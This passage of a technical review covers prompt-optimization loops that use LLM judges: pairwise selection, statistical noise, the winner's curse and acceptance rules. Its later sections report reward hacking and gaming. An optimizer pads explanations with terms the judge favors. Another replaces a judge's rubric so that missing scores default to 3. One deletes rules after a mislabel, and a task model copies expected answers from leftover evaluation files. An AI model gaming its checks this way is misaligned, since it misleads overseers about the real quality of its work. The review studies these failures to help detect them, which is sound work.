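$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}, \qquad R_i' = R_i + 32\,(S_i - E_i)$$

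where $S_i$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The optimizer then rewrites the loser, and the new version joins the pool at 1500.

On the prompts with explicit requirements, 81.1% of the final prompts passed all 20 attempts when pairs were chosen by Elo rating, and 82.4% did when pairs were chosen at random. The margins of error are about six points, so there is no sign that Elo ratings help. Singhal and colleagues believe this is because the ratings are updated after a single verdict, which carries too little information and makes the choice of pairs effectively random.

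Another possible explanation is that Elo ratings make the method behave much like a loop with a single incumbent. After the first duel, the winner has 1516 points, the loser 1484, and the rewrite of the loser 1500, so the next duel is between the winner and the rewrite. If the winner keeps winning, it faces the newest rewrite in every later duel, the older instructions never return, and the edits accumulate on one line of rewrites. Consistent with this, prompts grew to 6.4 times their original length with Elo ratings and 4.7 times with random pairs.

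The task also left little room for a better selection rule to improve the results. Standard PrefPO reached 90% of its final pass rate within the first five of its fifteen rounds, and the final prompt was chosen using software checks.

### Searching a tree

UPA, the method from Peng and colleagues, organizes the pool as a tree. The starting instruction is the root, and each rewrite is a child of the instruction it came from. An instruction can have up to three children.

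In each of 100 rounds, UPA starts at the root and moves down until it reaches an instruction with room for another child. At each branch, it follows the child $v$ of parent $u$ with the highest value of

$$Q(v) + 0.1\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}} - 0.2\,D(v)$$

$Q(v)$ is the average result of the comparisons in that branch, $N$ counts visits, and $D(v)$ measures how similar the instruction is to its siblings. The formula favors branches that have done well or had few visits, and it penalizes instructions that resemble their siblings. The optimizer then writes a new child, and the judge compares it with its parent on five questions. The judge can report a tie, a slight preference or a strong preference, and it sees each pair in both orders.

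These comparisons are only between parents and children, so two instructions in different branches may never meet. UPA connects them with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives every instruction a single hidden quality $\theta$. If a child wins a share $\pi$ of comparisons with its parent, the difference in quality is

$$\theta_{\text{child}} - \theta_{\text{parent}} = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Differences add up along a path. A child that wins 60% against the root is ahead by 0.41. If a grandchild wins 55% against that child, that adds 0.20, for a total of 0.61. The model predicts that the grandchild would win about 65% against the root, though the judge has never compared the two.

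The model places all instructions on a single scale, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Its estimates are also very uncertain with only five questions. An instruction that wins three of five has an estimated lead of 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.82. UPA therefore subtracts half the standard deviation accumulated along each path when it ranks the instructions. It keeps the top five and compares every pair of them on ten more questions. With each comparison run in both orders, this final tournament takes 200 judge calls, whereas a tournament of all 101 instructions would take 101,000.

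Choosing the final instruction by its win rate against its own parent gave an average accuracy of 64.7, compared with 69.3 for the full method. A high win rate may only mean that the parent was poor. Ranking by path without the tournament gave 68.3. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o as the optimizer raised accuracy from 66.5 to 69.3, while using a stronger judge added at most 0.3 points.

UPA cost $1.41 per dataset, about ten times as much as SPO. When Peng and colleagues gave SPO a comparable budget, it averaged 65.2, slightly below the 66.3 reported for its usual short run. One result on small test sets doesn't prove that longer runs make SPO worse, but it gives no reason to expect that paying for more rounds of a single-incumbent loop will improve the score.

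### When a simple loop is enough

A single-incumbent loop makes sense when the starting instruction is crude and the judge reliably recognizes better outputs. Most of the improvement then comes early, from changes large enough to detect with a few comparisons. Xiang and colleagues needed only ten rounds. A more elaborate search is also harder to justify when the task model is strong, since UPA's lead over SPO shrank to about one point on GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

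A pool is more useful when the candidates are close in quality, the judge is noisy, or the prompt will handle enough inputs for a gain of one or two points to matter. With six instructions or fewer, the loop can compare every pair. Six instructions on 25 inputs take 375 judge calls, and a rule for choosing pairs could save little. For a pool of 20 or more, Double Thompson Sampling or Self-Sparring is worth the extra code.

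A cheap compromise is to run the simple loop but save every rejected candidate, along with the outputs. At the end, the judge compares the final incumbent, the original instruction and the two or three strongest other candidates on inputs the loop has not used. This comparison gives another chance to a candidate that was rejected because of one bad verdict, and it shows whether the final incumbent still beats the original instruction. Comparing every pair of five finalists on 25 inputs takes 250 judge calls, or 500 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The corresponding stage of UPA used ten questions and cost six cents.

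## Accepting a change when the verdicts are noisy

If a candidate instruction and the current one are equally good, the candidate will still win 15 or more of 25 comparisons about one time in five. A loop that accepts any majority will accept such a candidate half the time. Over many rounds, chance can account for a large share of the accepted changes.

### Three sources of error

A measured win rate can be wrong because the sampled inputs happen to suit one instruction, because the task model and the judge give different results when rerun, or because the judge consistently favors something that people don't value.

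Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the judge picks the candidate's output for input $x$, allowing for the randomness of both models. If the loop draws $n$ inputs and repeats the whole comparison $m$ times on each, the expected squared error of the measured win rate is

$$\underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_x[h(x)]}{n}}_{\text{input sampling}} + \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}_x[h(x)(1-h(x))]}{nm}}_{\text{model randomness}} + \underbrace{B^2}_{\text{judge bias}}$$

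where $B$ is the gap between the candidate's judge reward and its true quality, both measured as win rates. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates input sampling from model randomness in this way. More inputs reduce both of those errors, and more repeats reduce only the randomness. Neither changes $B$.

Suppose the judge picks the candidate's ticket summary 90% of the time on half of the tickets and 20% of the time on the other half, for a long-run win rate of 55%. One comparison on each of 100 tickets gives a standard error of 5.0 points, while four comparisons on each of 25 tickets give 7.8 points. When new inputs are available, using them is therefore better than repeating comparisons on the same ones.

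When inputs are scarce, repeated runs can still help a lot. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has only 164 problems. Wang calculates that two models tested on it separately must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging repeated runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

Each repeat has to rerun the steps whose randomness it is meant to average out. SPO's four judge calls all cover the same stored answers, so they average out the judge's randomness but not the task model's. A cache can also hide the judge's randomness. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that 99.8% of repeated judge calls had at first returned a stored copy of an earlier response, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Judges are seldom that consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance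 in pointwise scores to differences between repeated calls on the same question.

Anand's results also show how judge bias limits the differences that can be detected. Four judges compared 12 models with a fixed baseline, in both orders. With one judge, two models' win rates had to differ by 19.1 points to be distinguishable on 30 inputs, and by 9.8 points on 805. By Anand's formula, the required difference would still be about nine points with unlimited inputs, because different judges favor different models. Two versions of one instruction may differ less in style than two models do, which would lower the required difference. But the estimate leaves out any preference that all four judges share.

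A large sample can make a biased result look more certain. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the number of inputs grew, because the intervals narrowed while the error from the choice of judge and prompt stayed the same.

A judge's generosity doesn't distort a comparison between two prompts if it is the same for both, even though *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94% of the variance in one benchmark's results to how generous each judge is.

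### How random judge errors shrink a real lead

Let $p$ be the candidate's true win rate and $a$ the judge's accuracy, meaning how often it picks the better output. The judge picks the candidate's output when that output is better and the judge is right, or when it is worse and the judge is wrong. The observed win rate is therefore

$$W = ap + (1-a)(1-p)$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

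$$W - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2a-1)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

so judge errors multiply the candidate's lead by $2a-1$. The standard error of a win rate near one half is about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. For the expected lead to equal two standard errors, the loop needs about

$$n \approx \frac{1}{(2a-1)^2\,(p-\frac{1}{2})^2}$$

comparisons. The table applies this to a candidate with a true win rate of 60%, using the accuracies that Wu and colleagues measured for Llama (0.59) and Claude (0.87) on the Geometric task.

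| Judge accuracy | Share of the lead that remains | Observed win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 60.0% | 100 |
| 0.87 | 0.74 | 57.4% | about 180 |
| 0.59 | 0.18 | 51.8% | about 3,100 |

The weaker judge needs $(0.74/0.18)^2 \approx 17$ times as many comparisons as the stronger one. Even with these sample sizes, the measured lead will fall short of two standard errors about half the time, so a reliable test needs more comparisons.

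The calculation assumes that one output in each pair is truly better and that the judge's errors are independent. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy only where the two instructions led to different answers, so the counts apply to inputs of that kind. The most important assumption is that the judge is equally accurate whichever instruction produced the better output.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula, which allows the two accuracies to differ. Let $q_1$ be the judge's accuracy when the candidate's output is better, and $q_0$ its accuracy when the incumbent's is. Then

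$$W = q_1 p + (1-q_0)(1-p)$$

Suppose the judge is biased toward the candidate's style, so that $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$. A candidate equal to the incumbent then wins 60% of the judge's comparisons, and one with a true win rate of 40% still wins 54%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct for judge errors by estimating both accuracies from human labels. If both equal $a$, the correction only divides the observed lead by $2a-1$. This can't turn a win into a loss, so it doesn't help in choosing which instruction to keep. It also magnifies any error in the observed rate, by a factor of 5.6 for the weaker judge.

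Correcting for the judge's errors could change the decision when its accuracy differs between the two instructions' outputs, but then its accuracy has to be measured on both sets of outputs. Fiedler tested using one set of accuracy estimates for two models. On biology questions, where a judge was much less reliable for one model than for the other, the corrected comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence. A rewritten instruction that changes the style of the outputs could cause the same problem, because accuracy measured on the original instruction's outputs may not apply to the candidate's.

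### The winner's curse

Choosing the best of several candidates adds another error. Suppose eight candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent, and the loop compares each one with the incumbent on 25 inputs. Each measured win rate has a standard error of 10 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the eight will average about 64%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The errors usually favor the candidate that measures best, so its measured lead is too large on average.

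Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model a loop that writes $K$ candidates per round and tests them all on the same inputs. They split the measured gain of candidate $k$ into three parts:

$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is candidate $k$'s true gain over the incumbent, $c$ is an error that all the candidates share, and $\eta_k$ is candidate $k$'s own error. The shared error arises because every candidate is compared with the same incumbent. If the incumbent did unusually well on these inputs, all the candidates look worse than they are.

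Let $s$ be the spread of the true gains and $e_\eta$ the spread of the candidates' own errors. The spread of the measured gains within a round is then $\sigma = \sqrt{s^2 + e_\eta^2}$, and the share of its variance that is real is $r = s^2/\sigma^2$. On fresh inputs, the best-measured candidate's gain is too high by an average of

$$(1 - r)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates. If the true gains have a spread of 3 points and the errors a spread of 6, then $\sigma$ is 6.7 and $r$ is 0.2. The winner appears 6.9 points better than the average candidate, but only 1.4 of those points are real.

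The curse also affects a loop that tests one candidate at a time, because the loop keeps only candidates with a positive result. Take a harmful change whose true effect is $-e$, measured with a normally distributed error of standard deviation $e$. The loop accepts it only if the error exceeds $+e$, which happens 16% of the time. The average error in those cases is

$$e\,\frac{\phi(1)}{1-\Phi(1)} \approx 1.53\,e$$

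where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. With $e$ equal to 4 points, the loop accepts the change about one time in six and records an average gain of 2.1 points. The change actually does 4 points of harm.

### What happened in complete runs

Hu and Tang tested these ideas on loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model received the current instruction and four inputs it had got wrong, then wrote four rewrites. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). The loop scored candidates against known answers on a fixed set of inputs, and Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on another 600.

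Most rewrites made the instruction worse. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. With 16 inputs, the winner's true lead over the average candidate was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead.

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study with hypotheses fixed in advance and eight runs per setting. The final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the loop's own inputs than on held-out ones when the loop used 16 inputs, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256. On Banking77 with 16 inputs, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

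The problem is worse when the starting prompt already works. With Qwen3.5-4B, 16 inputs and a competent starting instruction, the recorded gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the held-out changes were −1.5 and +0.2. GEPA, also starting from a strong prompt and using 16 validation inputs, recorded gains of 25 points on both tasks, of which 1.6 and 4.1 points were real.

The model accurately predicted how much, on average, the gains accepted in the first round were overestimated. With 16 inputs, it predicted 9.0 points, and the observed figure was 9.1. But its predictions were off by several points in individual settings, so the formula can't correct the result of a single run.

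### Lock-in

In the model, each round uses fresh inputs, but most loops reuse the same ones. An incumbent that won partly by luck then keeps its high score, and each later candidate has to beat it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It acts like a hidden margin, so the loop accepts fewer changes.

Their data fit this explanation. With 16 inputs, changes accepted against an already selected incumbent were overrated by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 points the fresh-input model implied. In rounds 11 to 20, only 1.7% of candidates beat the incumbent on the loop's own inputs, although 16% had a higher held-out score. Most of those held-out gains were too small to distinguish from zero, so it is unclear whether lock-in blocked many real improvements.

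Drawing new inputs every round removes lock-in and any protection it gives. In a small test on TREC, the loop with new inputs accepted twice as many changes but finished with a smaller true gain, 14.4 points against 21.3. Three runs per version are too few to justify avoiding new inputs, but they work best with a stricter acceptance rule or more comparisons per round.

SPO can have a similar problem when it keeps its questions fixed and stores the incumbent's answers, because an unusually good set of answers remains the standard until a candidate beats it. Running the incumbent again each round would remove the luck that comes from the task model's randomness.

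### Acceptance rules

The simplest rule, often called greedy, accepts any candidate that scores higher than the current instruction. Hu and Tang compared it with three stricter rules. The table gives each rule's final gain in held-out accuracy over the starting instruction, in points.

| Rule and number of inputs | Condition for accepting the best candidate | TREC, 1.5B model | TREC, 7B model | Banking77, 1.5B model | GSM8K, 1.5B model |
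|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 16 | It scores higher than the incumbent | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| McNemar test, 16 | Its lead is significant at the 5% level | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Select-then-confirm, 16 | It was best on half of the inputs and also beats the incumbent on the other half | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
| Bayes gate, 16 | Its measured gain and its estimated true gain are both positive | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 |
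| Greedy, 256 | It scores higher than the incumbent | 24.2 | 20.4 | −0.5 | 3.1 |

None of the stricter rules reliably beat greedy acceptance. The McNemar test, which uses only inputs where exactly one instruction is right, accepted two changes in eight runs with the 1.5B model on TREC. Greedy acceptance accepted 22 there, four of them harmful, and finished well ahead. Using 256 inputs helped far more on TREC than the stricter rules did, but required sixteen times as much evaluation.

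The Bayes gate estimates how good rewrites usually are from an earlier pilot run. If their true effects have mean $\mu$ and spread $s$, and each measurement has an independent error of size $e$, the best margin for a single decision is

$$\tau = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

With $\mu = -3$, $s = 4$ and $e = 8$ points, a candidate should need a measured lead of 12 points to be accepted. Using four times as many inputs would halve $e$ and lower the required lead to 3 points. In tests of single decisions on fresh inputs, this rule beat greedy acceptance, mainly by accepting fewer changes, but the advantage disappeared in complete runs on reused inputs.

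*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that works like a series of bets and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Compare the candidate with the incumbent on one input, and skip ties.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1.5 if the candidate wins and by 0.5 if it loses.
4. Accept the candidate if the wealth reaches 20. Reject it if the inputs run out first.

A candidate no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the threshold of 20, however often the loop checks. This guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 20 such candidates could still accept one on average.

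PACE did well in ZayxShawn's experiments with small Qwen models. When the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful line, PACE accepted only its removal. That removal raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so even a strict test was unlikely to miss it. Greedy acceptance also made other changes, and 30% to 42% of all its changes brought no improvement. With a milder fault, PACE gained 14 points, compared with 18 for greedy acceptance. Strict tests sacrifice more improvement when progress comes in small steps, which probably explains much of the difference from Hu and Tang's results.

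PACE can use a judge's preferences instead of correct answers, but its standard bet is too large for small improvements. Its wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the decided comparisons:

$$W\ln 1.5 + (1-W)\ln 0.5 > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad W > 0.63$$

Betting a fifth of the wealth instead of half lowers this threshold to 55%. A candidate that wins 60% of the time would then typically need about 150 decided comparisons to be accepted. The 5% guarantee also assumes that a useless candidate wins no more than half of its comparisons, which may be false if the judge is biased.

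### Noise scales for GEPA and SkillOpt

A quick calculation can show whether a gain is large enough to take seriously. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested GEPA and SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice that accompanies the prompt. If an optimizer tries $k$ candidates on $n$ inputs, and the difference in score between candidate and baseline has standard deviation $\sigma_\Delta$ across inputs, they estimate the gain that luck alone could produce as

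$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

The table gives results for DeepSeek V4 Flash on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. All gains are in points.

| Optimizer and task | Inputs | Candidates | Validation gain | Noise scale | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 1.3 | 3.8 | −0.8 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
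| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 7.9 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 0.4 |

SkillOpt and GEPA both gained 6.0 points on MATH-500, but only GEPA's gain carried over to the test data, while SkillOpt's almost vanished. SkillOpt had tried more candidates on fewer inputs, which made its noise scale larger, and its gain did not exceed that scale as GEPA's did.

The formula is only a rough guide because its square-root factor is too high when there are few candidates, as Hu and Tang point out. For three candidates, the factor is 1.48, but the exact value is 0.85. With exact values, the four scales would be about 2.7, 2.0, 6.0 and 6.3 points, close to the medians that Giummarra and colleagues found by simulation.

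A large gain on the selection inputs can also fail to carry over to the test for reasons other than luck. With Qwen3.8-27B as the task model, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on its HotpotQA selection inputs and lost 3.2 on the test. Giummarra and colleagues had no simulated noise distribution for that run, and they caution against using the scale as an acceptance threshold.

The loops from GEPA, SkillOpt, and Hu and Tang all scored outputs against known answers. A loop without labels has the same winner's curse, and its judge adds random errors and a consistent bias.

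### A procedure for accepting changes

These results support a lenient rule for accepting changes during the search, because a later round can still undo a bad one. They also support a strict test before the winning prompt replaces one in use.

1. Divide the inputs before the run. Use one group for the search and keep at least 200 for the final test. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, similarly separate exploring, selecting and evaluating prompts, and advise setting the target in advance.
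2. Measure the noise by running the incumbent twice on the same inputs and asking the judge to compare the two sets of outputs in random order. The true difference is zero. Repeat this with several batches of the size planned for each round. For separate verdicts without ties, the win rates should vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about $50/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 10 points for 25 inputs. A larger spread suggests that the verdicts aren't independent, perhaps because one judge call covers several outputs. If the outputs are all identical, check for a cache.
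3. Set the margin before seeing any results. During the search, a simple majority is acceptable if each round uses as many inputs as the budget allows. For the final test, a candidate needs at least 56% of 200 comparisons to make a lucky pass unlikely (about 5%). This accepts a candidate with a long-run win rate of 60% about nine times in ten, but one with 55% only about four times in ten.
4. Count every candidate tried, including the rejected ones. To estimate how much luck could have helped the best, multiply the noise from step 2 by 1.03 for four candidates, 1.49 for nine or 1.87 for twenty. With twenty candidates and 25 inputs each, a best win rate of 69% is no evidence of improvement.
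5. Test the winner against the original instruction on the reserved inputs, running both again. Hu and Tang found that even 64 unused inputs removed the average bias from the recorded gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, though that is still too large to confirm a small gain. If the winner fails, keep the original. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that did this. It withdrew an edit whose gain had stayed within two standard errors after reserved tasks failed to confirm it. Any further candidate tested on the same reserved inputs counts as another attempt and needs a larger margin.
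6. Add the blind comparison by people described earlier, since fresh inputs correct for luck but not for the judge's bias.

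## How optimization exploits the judge's errors

A judge's consistent preferences carry over to new inputs, so a loop that generates many candidate prompts and keeps those with the highest judge reward will tend to favor whatever the judge overrates.

### Why consistent error is worse than noise

Suppose the current instruction for the ticket summaries has both a judge reward and a true quality of 0.60. The optimizer writes two candidates. Candidate A asks for the error code and any fix the customer has tried. Candidate B asks for a confident tone and a closing sentence saying that the summary covers everything important.

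| Instruction | True quality | Judge reward |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, which adds missing facts | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| B, which adds wording the judge likes | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The loop accepts B, although the closing sentence leaves less room for facts and the summaries get slightly worse. The new wording is then hard to remove, because a later candidate without it loses 0.10 of judge reward, twice what A gained by adding the missing facts.

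Suppose each summary's score also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The next table gives the chance that the loop selects B over A.

| Judge | 25 inputs | 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy but unbiased | 11% | 0.7% |
| Noisy, with the bias above | 81% | 96% |

More inputs help only with the unbiased judge.

The same problem affects a larger group of candidates. Let $s$ be the spread of the candidates' true effects, $b$ the spread of their effects on the gap between judge reward and true quality, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two. If both effects are normally distributed around zero, the candidate with the highest judge reward out of $K$ has an average true gain of

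$$\kappa_K\,\frac{s^2 + \rho s b}{\sqrt{s^2 + b^2 + 2\rho s b}}$$

where $\kappa_K$ is again the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, or 1.03 for four. With $s = 3$ points, $b = 4$ points and no correlation, the best of four candidates gains 5.2 points of judge reward and 1.9 points of true quality. About a third of the apparent improvement is real, and the loop still makes progress.

True quality falls on average only if $\rho < -s/b$, which is −0.75 in this example. For that to happen, what the judge likes must conflict strongly with what people need, as when the judge favors padding that displaces facts from a two-sentence summary. As the loop runs out of real improvements, $s$ shrinks and a weaker conflict is enough. If $s$ falls to 1 point while $b$ stays at 4, the correlation only has to be below −0.25. Judge reward and true quality can therefore rise together in the early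 rounds, and true quality can fall later while the reward keeps rising.

### Earlier evidence from training and self-refinement

This rise and fall is called overoptimization, and researchers first measured it in model training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judgment with a large "gold" reward model (a network trained to score outputs). They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and tracked the scores from both the gold and smaller models.

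The score from the small model kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell. When the optimizer simply picked the best of several outputs, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from its starting point. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2$ and returns to its starting level at $d = 4$. In reinforcement learning, a penalty on KL divergence raised the small model's score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score.

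Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, fitted a new law to similar experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and imitators of 0.6 to 4 billion. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. These curves describe reward models trained on preference data. A judge that works from a written prompt has no comparable training set, so we can't use the curves to predict when a prompt loop will peak.

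*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) is a closer precedent because it changed no model weights. One language model wrote essays, scored and criticized them under a different prompt, then revised them with the criticism in its context. Human annotators scored the same essays by the same criteria, and the model's scores diverged from theirs. This is *in-context reward hacking*, in which feedback in the model's context leads it to exploit the judge. A prompt-optimization loop can make such an exploit permanent by writing it into the instruction.

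### Four faults in production loops

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi's field report, gives the most detailed accounts from working prompt loops. The loops ran for several months on contract analysis, compliance review and code quality.

In compliance review, the task model flagged faulty contract clauses and explained each decision, and a judge compared the explanations with a human reviewer's. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer rewrote the instruction so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change.

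Some of that rise may have come from the judge passing correct explanations that it would previously have failed. Wahi also describes the judge failing a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, so 23.1% may have understated how good the explanations were. The two percentages are also hard to reconcile, because the compliance sets have at most 19 cases each and no single total of 19 or fewer can produce both figures. Either the figures pool several sets, or the number of explanations scored changed between runs.

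The second case came from a loop that optimized a judge's own prompt by comparing the judge's ratings of code, from 1 to 5, with reference ratings. The optimizer replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote ordinary prose. The software that extracted its ratings found none and filled in a 3 for each one without reporting an error. The average error against the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the broken prompt.

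Always answering 3 can give a lower average error than a real judge's ratings because 3 is near the middle of the scale. If the reference ratings are 2, 3, 3 and 4, always answering 3 gives an average error of 0.5. A generous judge that answers 3, 4, 4 and 5 ranks all four correctly but has an average error of 1.

In the third case, a program converted reviewers' feedback into labels. When it didn't find particular text in a record, it labelled the clause compliant, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the program labelled it compliant. The task model correctly reported the omission, and the judge marked that answer wrong because it contradicted the label. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the instruction.

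In the fourth, the task model could open files left over from earlier evaluations. It copied the expected answers from them and scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contracts. Without access to the files, it scored 68.1%.

These cases need different repairs, and a perfect judge would have prevented only the first.

| Location of the fault | What happened | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | It rewarded standard terms | The judge or its criteria |
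| Evaluation software | It turned missing ratings into 3s | The handling of missing ratings |
| Labels | A violation had a compliant label | The label and the program that made it |
| Access | The model could read the answers | The files available to the model |

A loop without labels avoids the third fault in its original form. It can still have a similar fault, because a mistake in the written requirements would mislead the judge in the same way.

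Wahi recorded these failures while pursuing other goals, so the examples can't show how often such failures happen. In the main account, the loop promoted the prompt with the missing rubric and a person caught it, but a table counts the same incident among the changes that automatic checks rejected or reversed.

### Prompts that narrow their own criteria

Singhal and colleagues looked for a related problem, which they call prompt hacking, in the 148 prompts with requirements that software can check. They define it as adding restrictions beyond the criteria to make a pass more likely. For example, TextGrad changed a request for at least 50 sentences into one for exactly 65. GPT-4.1 judged each prompt three times, and the researchers used the majority verdict.

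| Prompts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| TextGrad | 85.8% |
| PrefPO | 37.2% |
| PrefPO with minimal edits | 31% |
| Original, unoptimized | 12.8% |

The flags on untouched prompts show how unclear the boundary is. One of those prompts asked for startup ideas for developing regions, with the answer in English. The detector flagged the request for English because the criteria didn't mention language. Its three votes usually agreed, so it was fairly consistent, but no human checked its accuracy.

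Length could explain much of the ranking. Suppose the detector flags text at a constant rate, so that a prompt $L$ times as long as the original has a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 0.128)^L$$

of getting a flag. With the average lengths given earlier, this predicts 87% for TextGrad, 47% for PrefPO and 26% for the minimal-edit version. The match is rough, and the lengths cover all the prompts produced during optimization. It still suggests that TextGrad's prompts may attract more flags mainly because they contain more instructions, without each added line being worse. People who use those prompts have to live with the extra restrictions either way.

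Prompt hacking in this sense differs from reward hacking as defined earlier. The outputs did pass the software checks more often, so the optimizer was not exploiting a mistaken verdict. However, the outputs may be worse in ways the checks don't measure. For example, a limit of 200 words will satisfy a requirement for fewer than 300, but it may cut material the reader wanted.

### Weights, selection and prompts

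In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi asks whether training, selection among outputs and prompt optimization differ in how severely they exploit a judge. The paper uses mathematics and published evidence, with no new experiments on language models.

| Method | Typical limit | How a judge's error spreads | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Data, computing power, penalties on change | It becomes part of the model | Weights, which are hard to interpret |
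| Selection | Number of outputs per input | More samples turn up rarer errors | The outputs and the judge's choices |
| Prompt optimization | Rounds, length, number of edits | One line can affect every later output | The full text, but not its effects |

For selection, a short calculation shows why the number of samples matters. If the task model produces an output that the judge badly overrates only once in 200 attempts, ten samples will include one about 5% of the time. A hundred samples will include one 39% of the time, and a thousand almost always will. Picking the best of $n$ outputs also has a known limit on KL divergence:

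$$d_{\text{KL}} \leq \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

No similar formula relates the length of an edit to its effect on outputs. A line like "Mark a clause compliant unless the violation is certain" is only nine words long but could change the verdict on every doubtful clause. Limits on edits make a prompt easier to review, but they don't limit how much the outputs can change.

A limit on KL divergence itself does restrict how much the judge can be fooled. If the judge's errors lie within a range of width $M$, and $p_0$ is the starting prompt, then

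$$|g(p) - g(p_0)| \leq M\sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{KL}}}{2}}$$

With $M = 1$ and a divergence of 0.02, the gap between judge reward and true quality can change by at most 0.10. Using this bound requires the probabilities of outputs under both prompts, which commercial providers often don't supply.

The bound is only a maximum, so it can't rank two prompts by risk. Wahi's counterexample has three possible outputs, all worthless and equally likely at the start. The judge mistakenly gives the second a reward of 1 and the others 0.

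| | Chance of each output | KL divergence | Judge reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Large shift | 70%, 15%, 15% | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Small shift | 33%, 40%, 27% | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The large shift goes about twenty times as far and earns less undeserved reward than the starting point, because it moves away from the output the judge overrates.

A second example compares the methods on five outputs. In one version, the judge overrates two rare, low-quality outputs. In the other, its largest error is on the most common output, which is also the worst. Average true quality starts at 0.31 in both.

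| Method | Judge overrates rare outputs | Judge overrates the most common output |
|---|---|---|
| Free reweighting of outputs, standing in for training | Rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 | Falls |
| Selection from up to 4,096 samples | Rises to 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 | Falls |
| Restricted reweighting, standing in for prompting | Ends at 0.60 | Ends at 0.04 |

The restriction helped when the judge's errors were far from the model's usual behavior, but it gave almost no protection when the worst error involved something the model already did half the time. Real prompts don't reweight outputs by this simple rule, so the example can't be used to measure their risk. But the example does rule out the general claim that prompt optimization is safe because it changes less than training does.

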